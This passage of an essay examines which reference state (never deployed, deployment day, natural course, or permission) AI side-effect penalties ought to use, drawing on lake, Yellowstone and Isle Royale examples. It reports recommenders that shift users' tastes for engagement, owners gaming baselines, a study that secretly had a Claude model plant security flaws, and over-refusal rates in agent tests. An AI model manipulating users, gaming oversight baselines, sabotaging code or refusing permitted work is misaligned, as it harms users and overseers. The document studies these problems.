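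Some philosophers have tried to define doing harm by the kind of comparison that AI researchers use. One test, from Shelly Kagan, is whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. Jonathan Bennett's account asks, among other things, whether the victim would have suffered the same harm if the agent had been briefly paralysed. These are close to the "never built" and "on but idle" versions of the never-deployed reference, and they have similar faults. In one of Kagan's examples, a king's youngest son wastes his inheritance and starves because his elder brother won't feed him. The elder brother plainly only lets him starve, but Kagan's test counts the elder as doing harm, because the youngest would have inherited the throne if the elder had never existed. By the same test, an AI that never touched the lake could count as having killed the fish, because the authority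 would otherwise have spent the money on a hatchery.

If an AI already maintains something, stopping might seem to count as leaving the world alone. Suppose it has run oxygen pumps in the lake for five years. It switches them off, the fish suffocate, and its owner says that the AI merely stopped interfering. In an example from Warren Quinn, a man who usually lights his elderly neighbour's furnace rushes off one day to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. The man has allowed the death but not caused it, which seems to support the owner.

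Unlike the furnace, the pumps probably belong to the authority, so switching them off is more like moving someone else's net. The AI also has a job to do, whereas the neighbour's helper was a volunteer. The online essay *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* recalls Foot's example of an actress who stays at home on the night she is supposed to star in a play, and asks whether she ruined the performance or only allowed it to be ruined. Most theatre managers would probably say she ruined it. Even if the AI only allowed the deaths, that wouldn't excuse them, since people can have a duty to prevent harm.

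The AI may also have caused the need for the pumps, for example by slowing the river until the water went stale. Charlotte Unruh discusses such cases in *Letting Climate Change*. In one, someone puts poison in a teapot in the morning and could still warn the victim in the afternoon. Failing to warn the victim seems worse than failing to save a stranger, though it isn't a second poisoning. Most people think the poisoner should warn the victim even when the alternative is saving two strangers from drowning. But the poisoner may not run over a bystander to reach two victims in time. By this reasoning, an AI that made the water stale has a special duty to keep the fish alive, but it may not wreck a neighbouring lake to do so. Unruh thinks that governments and companies can have such duties for decades, even after their members have changed, so a company couldn't escape its duty by replacing the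 AI.

Switching off is therefore a poor null action for an AI with a job like this. Handing the pumps over, with enough notice, to staff who can run them comes closer to leaving the lake alone.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight the distinction deserves. McMahan himself finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than a whole human life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Samuel Scheffler argues that people need some such distinction to treat one another as responsible agents. His argument is a better reason to apply the distinction to the AI's owner than to the AI.

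### The bison in the river

Staff at Yellowstone National Park in the United States practice this kind of restraint and generally don't rescue wild animals from natural dangers. The American philosopher Holmes Rolston described a bison that fell through the ice of the Yellowstone River in February 1983. Park officials told people to leave it alone. Some snowmobilers got a rope around its horns anyway and nearly pulled it out, but they gave up when it grew dark, and the bison died overnight. Coyotes, ravens and later a grizzly bear fed on the carcass. Rolston defended the park's rule, although he noted that people would have saved a drowning human at once.

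Park staff act differently when they think people have already altered an animal's chances of survival. In 1984 melting ice stranded a grizzly and her three cubs on an island in Yellowstone Lake, where they would have starved. Staff took them back to the mainland because the species was endangered.

In May 2023 a visitor pushed a newborn bison calf out of the Lamar River after it was separated from its mother. Rangers tried several times to return it to the herd, but the herd rejected it. The calf kept approaching cars and people, and staff killed it. The visitor pleaded guilty to disturbing wildlife and paid a fine. The park told critics that it preserves natural processes, and that nearly a quarter of that spring's calves would die.

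That explains why the park doesn't rescue calves in general, but it explains little about this case, because the natural course had ended when the visitor pushed the calf out of the river. The rangers first tried offsetting, by putting the calf back where it would have been. When that failed, they could kill it, feed it or leave it on a road that people had built, and none of these was the natural course. An AI instructed to let nature take its course would need separate instructions for animals that people have already affected, and there may be many of them. Even a bison that falls through river ice with no human in sight is a doubtful case if a warmer climate has made the ice thinner.

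### Natural changes of taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) defines the natural course of events mathematically. It studies recommenders, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products people see. These choices can change what people like, so a recommender rewarded for keeping users engaged over a long period can get more reward by shifting their tastes towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. But tastes also change for other reasons, and penalizing every change would push the recommender to keep people's tastes as they are.

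Carroll and colleagues wanted to penalise only the changes that wouldn't have happened naturally. Ideally, they say, a natural change is one that a user would undergo with access to all the content, the ability to process it and full control over how their own tastes develop. No such user exists. As an approximation, they use the tastes a person would develop with a recommender that picks items at random. The deviation measure, in words, is:

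deviation = sum over time of (value of the chosen item by actual tastes − value of the same item by natural tastes)

Suppose a user has learned to value a conspiracy video at 0.9, but would have valued it at 0.1 after using the random recommender. Choosing that video adds 0.8 to the deviation.

They tested this on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. The users started close together and gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. In two parts of the circle they chose more predictably, so a recommender could increase engagement by driving them there. The researchers compared short-sighted recommenders, which consider only the next choice, with long-term ones. The penalised versions earned reward for items that users would value by three standards, with equal weight on each: their current tastes, their initial tastes and their natural tastes. Each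 figure below is an average over 1,000 runs:

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty was the most engaging, but it herded users into one part of the circle, where they chose things they would otherwise have disliked. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to their initial and natural tastes. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

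These figures depend on the users' true tastes, which no company knows. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to estimate tastes from records of what users saw and chose. The network overestimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's combined score, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. But its estimates still ranked the penalised version higher, and a recommender trained entirely on the network's simulated users did nearly as well as one trained on the "real" ones. The researchers had to assume they knew how tastes lead to choices, and they deliberately built a simulation that rewarded manipulation. The experiment shows that the penalty can work, but it doesn't show how often real recommenders need it.

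The approximation also changes what the definition means. The ideal of a well-informed user in full control is a standard for how tastes ought to develop, whereas the random recommender shows what happens when nobody selects the content, which is closer to the never-deployed reference. The two could differ a great deal. If nine out of ten videos in a company's catalogue are designed to make people angry, a random selection will mostly make people angry, and the company can change what counts as natural by changing the catalogue.

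Carroll and colleagues point out that earlier recommenders may already have pushed real users to extremes, and a forecast that starts from today would treat those extremes as the users' own tastes. They propose using each person's later choices to estimate what they were like at the beginning, and then simulating how they would have developed with a different recommender.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll and others, 2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when it can change what people want. Each one either allows some influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

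### How to make anything natural

An operator can make its conduct count as natural by repeating it. Suppose the authority accepts any withdrawal of water up to 10% above the average of the previous five years, and the power company has been taking 10 units a year. If the AI takes the maximum every year, it can take 14.4 units in the tenth year without any withdrawal having counted as unusual. The slave owner's beatings became "normal" in the same way. Zimmerman's approach blocks this if the authority calculates the average from years before the company arrived, or from lakes where the company doesn't operate.

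Another method is to start something that continues by itself. The AI releases a few dozen pike, which eat the smaller fish that clog the turbine screens. Ten years later the pike are breeding and the smaller fish are gone. The company reports, correctly, that nobody has managed the pike since the first release. In Foot's terms, the AI started the sequence, and the ten years since don't change that. But the authority can establish this only if someone recorded the release, so it should require a log of everything the AI introduces, removes or starts.

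Neglect is harder to detect because it looks like restraint. When electricity is expensive, the AI turns off the oxygen pumps, and its owner announces a new policy of respecting natural processes. Yellowstone can defend its policy more easily because it had the rule before the bison fell in and gained nothing when the animal drowned. The authority could hold the owner to the same standard by requiring it to say in advance which processes the AI will leave alone, then checking whether the AI does so when that costs money. If the AI lets the fish suffocate but clears the weeds that block the turbines, its owner is not practising restraint.

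## Which references do the rules and tests for today's AI agents use?

Developers' rules for today's AI agents mostly cover what an agent may do for its user. Developers rarely tell agents to let events unfold as they would have without them. An agent here is an AI that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a code editor. Its typical side effects are deleted files, unwanted purchases and messages to the wrong people.

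### What the user agreed to

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has two rules about side effects. One requires the agent and the user to agree on a scope that covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects it may cause, and when it must stop and ask. The other requires the agent to keep side effects small within that scope, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI added both rules in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* list no change to either in the August 2026 update.

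In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business trip to London, and the agent proposes flights, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. If the user accepts, the agent can spend $3,900 without breaking the rule. It breaks the rule if it also buys a $50 museum ticket, because OpenAI allows no exceptions for actions that merely seem to be in the user's interest. The reference is the set of changes the user agreed to, rather than the state of the user's bank account.

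A scope cannot list every detail, so OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for agents to fill in what is missing while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. The second rule covers these details, but its reference is less clear. It tells the agent to minimise "additional external impacts" without saying what they are additional to. The agent should prefer steps that are easy to reverse and make backups before irreversible ones, which suggests a comparison with the state before the task. It should also avoid surprising the user with lasting harm they might not have intended, which suggests a comparison with what the user expected. Elsewhere, the document uses inaction as a fallback when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict.

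Often it doesn't matter which of these the agent uses. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead, because archived messages are easy to restore. But every scope has to include a time limit, and the choice matters if time runs out after the agent has cancelled a flight and before it has booked the replacement. If the agent then does nothing, the user has no flight, which is neither what they had before nor what they agreed to. OpenAI tells the agent to prepare for a sudden shutdown, for instance by recording what it has done and how to undo it.

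These rules give an agent without a task no reason to interfere. It may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, and it shouldn't try to benefit humanity directly unless someone tells it to. At the lake, an AI with no instructions about the fish could let the stock fall from 50 to 30 and still comply. The rules also cover delegation, which some impact penalties miss, by requiring any agent that the first one enlists to keep to the same scope.

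### The cost of holding back

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, is less favorable to inaction. Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe, and that Anthropic considers the risk of an overcautious Claude as real as the risk of a harmful one. They accept that refusing is sometimes worth the loss. That loss exists only by comparison with the help Claude could have given, so an idle Claude falls short of this standard.

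The standard covers Claude's performance as a whole, though, not just its impact. An idle agent would also disappoint its user under OpenAI's rules. The constitution also generally ranks safety above helpfulness, where safety means not undermining people's ability to oversee and stop an AI.

Neither the constitution's list of priorities nor its account of helpfulness specifies a reference state for side effects. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules because rules can't anticipate every situation, but they acknowledge that relying on judgement makes a model's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. An outsider who wants to check whether Claude left something alone would first have to choose a reference state.

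### Checking the databases

Tests of agents have to specify a reference state, because a grader must compare the result with something. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes several tests, including AppWorld, in which agents write code that operates nine simulated apps. The graders compare the apps' databases before and after the task to check that the agent finished the job and changed nothing else.

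If the task is to pay a friend back $20, the databases should afterward show one new payment and a lower balance. If a contact has also disappeared, the agent fails for collateral damage, even though it paid the friend. In ClawsBench, a similar test with mock email, calendars and documents, agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs.

A before-and-after check is a small version of the deployment-day reference. It works in AppWorld because nobody else is using the apps, so the agent caused every difference.

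In a working office, other people and systems change the data while the agent works. Suppose a company asks an agent to archive 200 old messages in a shared mailbox. Meanwhile, 12 new messages arrive and a colleague deletes 30. The check finds 242 changes, 42 more than the task called for, and attributes them all to the agent. An agent trained on this score would have a reason to block incoming mail, much as agents in the early grid worlds destroyed new growth. The check can also miss damage if, for example, the agent deletes a contract and a colleague spends an hour rebuilding it before the check, so that the databases match again.

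Testers could avoid this by starting two runs from the same saved copy of the office, one with the agent and one without, and comparing the results. The run without the agent is the never-deployed reference. Getting both runs requires a simulator, because a real office can't be restarted from the same state.

Kovalenko and Redchych look instead at what the agent itself did. Each tool in their test world, EffectWorld, has a declared effect. It may calculate without touching data, read data, change data in a way that someone can correct later, or do something irreversible. Sending an email belongs in the last group. It adds only one message to the mailbox, so a count of changes would rate it as trivial, but the recipients have read it.

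A checking program then replays the agent's recorded actions against the declarations. The agent fails if it took an irreversible step that the user hadn't confirmed, changed something without reading it first, or repeated an action that shouldn't happen twice, such as placing an order. The colleague's 30 deletions aren't in the agent's record, so they don't count against it.

Replaying also shows whether a step was necessary. The program removes one action and runs the rest again. If the final state is the same and no new errors appear, the agent could have left that action out. This compares the action with doing nothing for that one step, and the comparison is exact because the program has a complete copy of the simulated world.

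The declarations help less if the agent never sees them. Extra training raised one small model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, but its habit of asking before irreversible steps carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. The researchers found that it had attached the habit to particular tool names. Such an agent might ask before deleting a meeting but cancel an order without asking.

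Someone also has to write accurate declarations. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets suppliers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only hints. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a survey of 98,291 tools, which found that such labels were widespread but too coarse to show what a tool does. Even an accurate declaration may cover only the first effect of an action. If an agent moves a meeting and the booking system then gives the room to somebody else, the agent's record shows only the moved meeting.

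### Smashing the vat

Some recent methods still use doing nothing as the reference. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. They prefer this to the never-deployed reference, which could repeatedly penalize or reward the agent for a single action.

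The experiment is based on an old Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It can smash vats next to it. Its task reward doesn't depend on the vats or on the person who is sometimes trapped in one.

The agent also receives a penalty and a bonus. The penalty is like Turner and colleagues', but counts only losses in how well the agent could achieve a set of random goals. The bonus uses the same goals but looks at them from the other person's position, and it is positive if the action leaves that person better placed than doing nothing would. Apart from a scaling factor, the total is:

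total reward = task reward − α × agent's loss + β × other person's gain

Here α and β set how much the penalty and the bonus count. These are some of the results, averaged over the end of training:

| Result | Task reward only | With penalty | With penalty and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vats left intact, simple layout | 3.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Empty vats left intact, C-shaped layout | 49.9% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
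| People rescued, vat on the direct route | 98.7% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| People rescued, vat off the direct route | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |

The agent with only a task reward rescued people by accident, when their vat was in its way. The penalty protected the vats in the simple layout, but it also made the agent leave people inside them. This is a small version of the asteroid problem, because the penalty counts the rescue as damage. The bonus solved this problem, but the method protected empty vats much less reliably in the C-shaped layout.

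The bonus is an interference incentive that the designers wanted. It depends on the agent being able to judge what is good for someone else. An agent that walks into a vat in this world is stuck there until the round ends, so it learns from its own experience how being trapped affects its prospects. It then assumes that the other person's prospects are similar. An AI at the lake can't learn from its own experience how low water affects a fish.

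### A default that isn't nothing

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the method that adjusts the penalty weight while the agent runs, compares each possible action with a designated default. Several weaker AI models score both, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores:

score of an action = its usefulness − λ × sum of |rating of the action − rating of the default|

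The penalty weight, λ, changes after every choice. The designers set a target rate of harmful choices, such as 5%. In the coding experiment, λ rises by 0.3 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.285 after a harmful choice and falls by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 after a harmless one, unless it is already at zero. Nineteen harmless choices therefore cancel the effect of one harmful choice, and the long-run rate of harmful choices settles at or below 5%.

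For that experiment, a Claude model wrote three solutions to each of 300 real software problems, with different amounts of effort. The researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw into the most thorough solution about half of the time. The default was the solution with the least effort:

| Selection rule | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
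| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, but with a 5% target it gained only 2.3 percentage points over always choosing the default. Even the least thorough solution changes the program, so the default isn't inaction.

A second experiment used text adventure games, which offered no way to do nothing, so the reference was whichever available move broke the fewest ethical rules. In one game, always choosing that move earned an average reward of 35.0. Ignoring the penalty earned 54.0, with a violation rate of 21.5%. With a target rate of 10%, the agent earned 49.0 and had a rate of 10.9%. The rate included only avoidable violations, those beyond the number in the reference move, so the least cruel move counts as harmless even if every move in a scene is cruel.

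The mathematical guarantee assumes that the default never causes harm. This is true by definition in the games, and true in the coding test because the researchers counted only planted flaws as harm and never planted one in the default. An unsolved software problem didn't count, even though it might be a security hole. The researchers tried four defaults in the coding test, and the rate of flawed solutions stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target each time. These results are reassuring about the control of λ, but they don't help someone decide which default is harmless in a moving car. The researchers accept that specifying a harmless default can be difficult. They also say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average.

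### Whether anyone permitted it

The agreed scope in OpenAI's rules and the confirmations in EffectWorld replace the comparison between worlds with a check on whether someone entitled to permit the change did so. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents this way, judging each action by the policies and permissions in force when the agent takes it. For example, an office assistant may be allowed to summarise a sales report for a manager, but not to send customer records to an outside address when someone asks a few messages later. Permission can also expire, so an action that was acceptable early in a conversation may be forbidden near the end.

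The test also counts refusing a permitted action as a failure, so an agent that refuses everything does badly. Among the 13 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 4% for forbidden actions and 17% for needless refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 2% and 7%. Mistral Large 3 had the highest rates of both, at 58% and 33%, so a model that refuses more isn't necessarily safer.

Using permission as the reference avoids several problems with the other references. Nobody has to forecast what would have happened without the AI. Other people's changes don't count against the AI, so it has no reason to prevent them. A large change is acceptable if the user asked for it, so the omelette example doesn't require a carefully chosen penalty weight. The power company also can't excuse draining the lake by saying a competitor would have done it anyway, because an AI that took the water without permission broke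 the rule regardless of the competitor's plans.

We can measure how far an AI's effects depart from what was permitted only if the permission states a quantity. If an AI is authorized to "take any measures needed to supply the town", it complies whether it leaves 45 units of fish or none. An owner who wants few limits on the AI will ask for wording like that. Requiring approval at every step isn't a good alternative, since OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial steps may get used to confirming everything. They would then be on record as consenting to steps they hadn't thought about.

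An AI can also cause a disaster while acting with permission. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* compares the value people get with an AI to the value they would have got if nobody had deployed it. It measures how far the AI has moved that value towards the value of a world unrelated to what anyone wants. Suppose the lake would be worth 100 to the town without the AI, and 20 if its condition had nothing to do with people's wishes. An AI that leaves it worth 90 has eliminated an eighth of the difference, and one that leaves it worth 30 has eliminated seven eighths. The result is the same whether or not the mayor signed a permit. However, the definition measures value by the designer's preferences, so the fish count only if the designer cares about them.

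The people who give permission are rarely the only ones affected. An angler downstream may never have heard of the AI, and the town's residents in fifty years can't be asked. Both companies' documents make some allowance for outsiders. OpenAI wants agents to disrupt non-users as little as possible, and Askell and Carlsmith distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should consider. These provisions can't rest on permission, because they protect people who haven't agreed to anything, so applying them requires some other way to judge how much an outsider has lost.

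The authority could appoint a guardian to give or refuse consent on behalf of the fish and future residents. If the power company then asked to draw down the lake by 10 units, the guardian would have to compare the lake with something to decide whether that was too much.

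## What if the references conflict?

Whoever speaks for the fish may want the lake to be both natural and free of human control. The US Wilderness Act of 1964 sets the same two aims for the country's wildest public land. It describes wilderness as land "untrammeled by man" that keeps its "primeval character", and requires managers to preserve its "natural conditions". Aplet and Cole explain in *The Trouble with Naturalness* that "untrammeled" means unrestrained, not undisturbed, so it rules out human control but not every human effect.

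Different people argued for the two aims from the start. In 1963 the zoologist Starker Leopold and his colleagues advised the national parks to recreate the conditions that the first white visitors had found, if necessary by culling elk, setting fires and bringing back lost species. Howard Zahniser, who wrote the Wilderness Act, wanted managers to be "guardians, not gardeners".

For years most land managers thought they could leave land alone and also keep it in its historical state. Early ecologists had taught that undisturbed vegetation returns to a stable state typical of its region, so keeping out loggers and livestock seemed enough. Aplet and Cole explain that it no longer is, partly because introduced species stay when people leave. Cheatgrass, for example, has permanently changed the pattern of fires in the Great Basin, a dry region of the western United States. The climate is also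 changing in one direction, so unmanaged land tends to drift towards conditions it has never had before. Managers therefore have to choose between intervening repeatedly to keep the historical species and letting the land change.

Aplet and Cole place landscapes on two separate scales, one for freedom from control and one for closeness to the original condition. The Arctic National Wildlife Refuge is high on both, and a city centre is low on both. A replanted prairie in Wisconsin resembles the original but is heavily managed. An old canal beside the Potomac, overgrown with foreign plants, is artificial but uncontrolled. They advise managers to decide which quality comes first rather than try to balance the two.

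### The wolves of Isle Royale

The US National Park Service had to make that decision on Isle Royale, a national park on a 45-mile-long island in Lake Superior. The island has no roads, hunting or permanent residents, and 99% of it is legally wilderness. Researchers have studied its wolves and moose since 1958. According to the Sierra Club's *Is Bringing New Wolves to Isle Royale National Park "Restocking the Zoo"?*, the wolves probably descended from three animals that crossed the frozen lake around 1949.

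Isle Royale had 50 wolves in 1980 and 14 two years later. After a partial recovery, the number fell from 24 in 2009 to eight in 2013 (Michigan Public, 2014) and to two by 2016. The last two were father and daughter, and also half-siblings. The National Park Service's *Why Relocate Wolves to Isle Royale?* attributes the decline to disease, inbreeding, a warmer climate and bad luck. In the winter of 2011–12, three wolves died in a flooded mine shaft, including a young female, one of the few females left on the island.

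Wolves had once crossed the ice to Isle Royale, bringing new genes. *The Canada Lynx (Lynx canadensis) of Isle Royale* (Licht, Moen and colleagues, 2015) estimates that the chance of an ice bridge forming in a given winter fell from 80% in 1958–59 to 10% in 2012–13, probably because of climate change. But one of the last wolves to cross, a male that arrived in 1997, fathered 34 offspring, and *Strongly deleterious mutations are a primary determinant of extinction risk* cites findings that harmful genes he carried may have prompted the collapse.

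In *The Importance of Restoring Wolf Predation on Isle Royale*, Vucetich and Peterson (2016), who ran the long study, argued for bringing in new wolves. They blamed the decline on inbreeding, which human-caused warming had worsened by melting the ice, and probably also on a disease that people had introduced. Without wolves, they expected growing numbers of moose to damage the forest. To those who wanted to keep people and nature separate, they replied that people had given up that option when they began harming the park. They were comparing the island with the course it would have taken without recent human influence, which resembles the never-deployed reference with humanity in place of the AI.

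The result depends on when "recent" begins. Caribou and lynx lived on the island for thousands of years before hunters and trappers wiped them out. Logging and fires on the mainland caused a boom in moose, and some swam to the island. So undoing human influence since 1950 suggests a reference state with wolves, while undoing it since 1800 suggests one with caribou and lynx, and possibly no moose for wolves to eat. Even the older community needed ice so that animals could cross from the mainland. In a simulation by Licht and colleagues, an isolated lynx population that nobody trapped had only a 14% chance of lasting 250 years, but it always survived when ten newcomers arrived every tenth year.

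David Mech (2013), in *The Case for Watchful Waiting with Isle Royale's Wolf Population*, doubted that people had caused the decline. He pointed out that, of nine wolves whose cause of death was known from around the time of the 1980s crash, seven had been killed by other wolves and two had starved. He also argued that the Park Service could intervene later if waiting failed, but could never undo an intervention. Waiting can be irreversible too, though, since the original wolves might die out and the moose might change the forest. Mech had hoped the wolves would recover by themselves, as they had before, but they didn't, and in 2017 he publicly supported bringing in new wolves.

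Wilderness Watch, a campaign group, wanted the wolves to come and go over the ice. It noted that three wolves had crossed in February 2015 and returned to the mainland after five days. In *Wolves and Isle Royale*, the group argued for protecting natural processes even if the wolves died out, and for thinking in centuries. Its reference was the natural course, meaning whatever happens without human direction, and an island without wolves can satisfy that. Animals have also returned to the island after dying out, as martens did after trappers eliminated them. In *Dynamic colonization history in a rediscovered Isle Royale carnivore*, Manlick, Romanski and Pauli (2018) found that the present martens probably came from Ontario around 1991, although they couldn't rule out human help. But treating the loss of ice as natural means ignoring a human effect because nobody intended it.

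The park's superintendent, Phyllis Green, told the Sierra Club that the aim was to keep all the island's components as they were "right now", which sounds like the deployment-day reference. But the island had only two wolves at the time. Green also said the system had probably been integral to the park since its creation, but Congress created the park in 1931, almost two decades before the wolves came. In practice, the officials used an average of the years when wolves were common.

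### Restore it, then leave it

The National Park Service's *Record of Decision* (2018) compares four plans. Officials could do nothing, release 20 to 30 wolves and then stop, release fewer at first but add more for at least twenty years, or wait for evidence that the island needed a predator. They chose the second plan, with the releases spread over three years. Under it, they could add more wolves for another two years if disease or another unforeseen event reduced the population below a set level, but none after the fifth year.

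This plan uses two references one after the other. Officials restore a historical state, then leave the island to its natural course. The time limit prevents the endless restocking that opponents feared, but it also means that the references can conflict again once the time is up. The Park Service moved 19 wolves in 2018 and 2019. These are some of the counts over the years, including those from Michigan Tech (2024) and Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Wolf Population Nears Historic High as Moose Numbers Plummet* (2026):

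| Year | Wolves | Moose |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | About 20 | 538 |
| 2013 | 8 | About 980 |
| 2016 | 2 | 1,300 |
| 2024 | 30 | 840 |
| 2026 | 37 | 524 |

*Researchers say remote Lake Superior island's wolves are thriving* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that there is no count for 2025 because the pilot fell ill. The moose population peaked at about 2,000 in 2019 and has since fallen by roughly three quarters. Wolves killed an estimated 24% of the moose in the year before the 2026 survey. During that survey, researchers saw no calves for the first time in 68 years.

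People still manage the wolves. CBS News' *Wolf population at Isle Royale National Park reaches highest levels* reports that the Park Service killed one in August 2025 because it repeatedly approached people. An ice bridge formed for two weeks in early 2026, but CBS News' *Isle Royale wolves inbred but likely to survive, study shows* reports that inbreeding and isolation remain a problem. The period for adding wolves ended in 2023. If inbreeding gets worse, officials will have to choose again between adding wolves and not intervening.

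### Can an AI satisfy every reference at once?

An authority that can't agree on a reference might tell its AI to respect all of them. At the lake, the never-deployed reference is 30 units of fish, the deployment-day reference is 50, the pre-industrial reference is 80 and the pre-human reference is 100.

Suppose the AI has to keep its largest deviation from any reference as small as possible. The best stock is then halfway between the lowest and highest references:

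(30 + 100) ÷ 2 = 65

At 65 units, the largest deviation is 35, but no reference describes a lake with that stock. To reach it, the AI has to raise the stock 35 units above what it would be without intervention. Its original plan, which left 45, raised it by only 15. A rule meant to respect everyone's idea of leaving the lake alone therefore requires more than twice as much intervention as the original plan.

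Only the two extreme references affect the result, so anyone can shift it by proposing a more extreme one. If a campaigner finds an old record that suggests the lake once held 140 units, the target rises to 85.

Adding up the deviations makes exaggeration less useful:

| Final stock | Largest deviation | Sum of the four deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (AI does nothing) | 70 | 140 |
| 45 (original plan) | 55 | 110 |
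| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 65 | 35 | 100 |
| 80 | 50 | 100 |

Any stock from 50 to 80 has the lowest possible sum, and this range doesn't change if the highest reference rises from 100 to 140. But the rule doesn't choose a stock within that 30-unit range, and people can influence the result by adding references instead of exaggerating them. If someone adds the present-natural lake, which holds 85 units, 80 becomes the only best answer. The list then has three entries for historical nature and one for the never-deployed world.

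The authority could weight the references differently to correct for this. But if one reference has more than half the total weight, the sum is lowest at that reference and the others have no effect. If none has more than half, the answer still moves from one reference to another as the weights change. Setting the weights is then another way of choosing the reference, and one that is harder for the public to follow.

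A more cautious rule would permit only actions that leave the lake no further from any reference than doing nothing would, so nobody's preferred lake would get further away. But doing nothing leaves 30 units, which matches the never-deployed reference, so the rule forbids any change in the stock. If that one reference were taken off the list, the same rule would allow any stock from 30 to 70, and the AI could more than double the fish.

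### Different places, different references

People can also use different references in different areas. The authority could use the never-deployed reference in a remote arm of the lake, the deployment-day reference along the farmed shore, and whatever the residents permit in the town harbour. *Anthropocene baselines* (2015) supports part of this idea. For ecosystems that people already dominate, it proposes new reference points based on what people and nature can sustain together, while still valuing the remnants of historical ecosystems.

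Zoning lets people with incompatible aims each have some land. It works best when the places are interchangeable. A country with fifty similar islands could restore half and leave the rest alone, but both sides at Isle Royale cared about that particular island.

Effects also cross zone boundaries. Loggers who never set foot on Isle Royale helped bring moose there, and emissions from all over the world melted its ice. Suppose the turbines in the lake's harbour kill 10 units of fish a year, 8 of which came from the protected arm. If the authority judges each action by the zone where it happens, the AI complies. The authority should instead judge each effect by the zone that suffers it, so that the 8 units count as a loss to the protected arm.

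A developer has a further reason to damage land if damage changes its zone. Once enough of the protected arm is polluted, its owner can argue that people now dominate it and that it needs a more realistic reference. Congress sets the boundaries of American wilderness areas by law, and only Congress can change them, which makes this tactic difficult. The lake authority could similarly refuse to accept later damage as a reason to move a boundary it has drawn.

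### Fish by one standard, water by another

A single place can have different references for different things. The authority might keep the water level as it was on deployment day, because houses stand on the shore, but aim for pre-industrial levels of pollution and fish stocks. For the residents' opinions, it might use the never-deployed reference, so that the AI has no reason to talk them out of fishing. The AI could then clean up the lake without removing the town.

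Ecologists have to help draw up the list of targets, because some combinations are impossible. Isle Royale has almost as many moose as in 1958, but nearly twice as many wolves. Its young fir trees, which moose eat in winter, grew only 2.7 centimetres in the latest year, compared with about 20 in years when moose eat little of them. Managers can't choose separate targets for wolves, moose and fir growth, because each affects the others. An AI with three incompatible targets would have to miss one, and its penalty weights would determine which.

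An owner can argue for whichever reference suits it on each item. After a dry year, the power company would want to compare the water level with the level on deployment day. If the fish were declining, it would want to compare their numbers with what they would have been without the AI. Each choice sounds reasonable by itself. The authority should therefore set the whole list before the AI starts, and include a few items in which the company has no stake.

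### Separating blame from goals

Vucetich and Peterson used one comparison to show both that people were responsible for the wolves' decline and that people should reverse it. Either claim could be true without the other. If Mech had been right that people hadn't caused the decline, the Park Service could still have wanted wolves to protect the forest. Even if people did cause it, releasing wolves might not be the right remedy. The Park Service based its official decision mainly on what wolves do for the island.

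At the lake, the authority could use the never-deployed reference to decide what the AI is responsible for, and the pre-industrial reference as a goal. It would then not have to blame an idle AI for fish that were already disappearing, or treat 30 units as a good result.

The two references conflict again if the AI is penalised for departing from either one. An AI ordered to restore the lake to 80 would be penalised for the 50 extra units it was told to produce. The authority therefore has to exempt the change it ordered, but nothing else. The AI should still be penalised if it floods a marsh while restoring the fish.

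An owner who profits from pursuing the goal shouldn't be the one who sets it. Otherwise the power company could announce that it wants a fuller lake, hold back the river, and sell the extra electricity. It could also use progress towards the goal to hide harm. If other people's conservation work raises the stock by 20 and the AI kills 10, the lake is still 10 units closer to the goal. The authority would have to report both figures to show the loss.

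### Who may choose?

All the main parties at Isle Royale wanted to protect nature, but they disagreed about which version of nature to protect. They could not have settled this by taking more measurements, so somebody had to decide.

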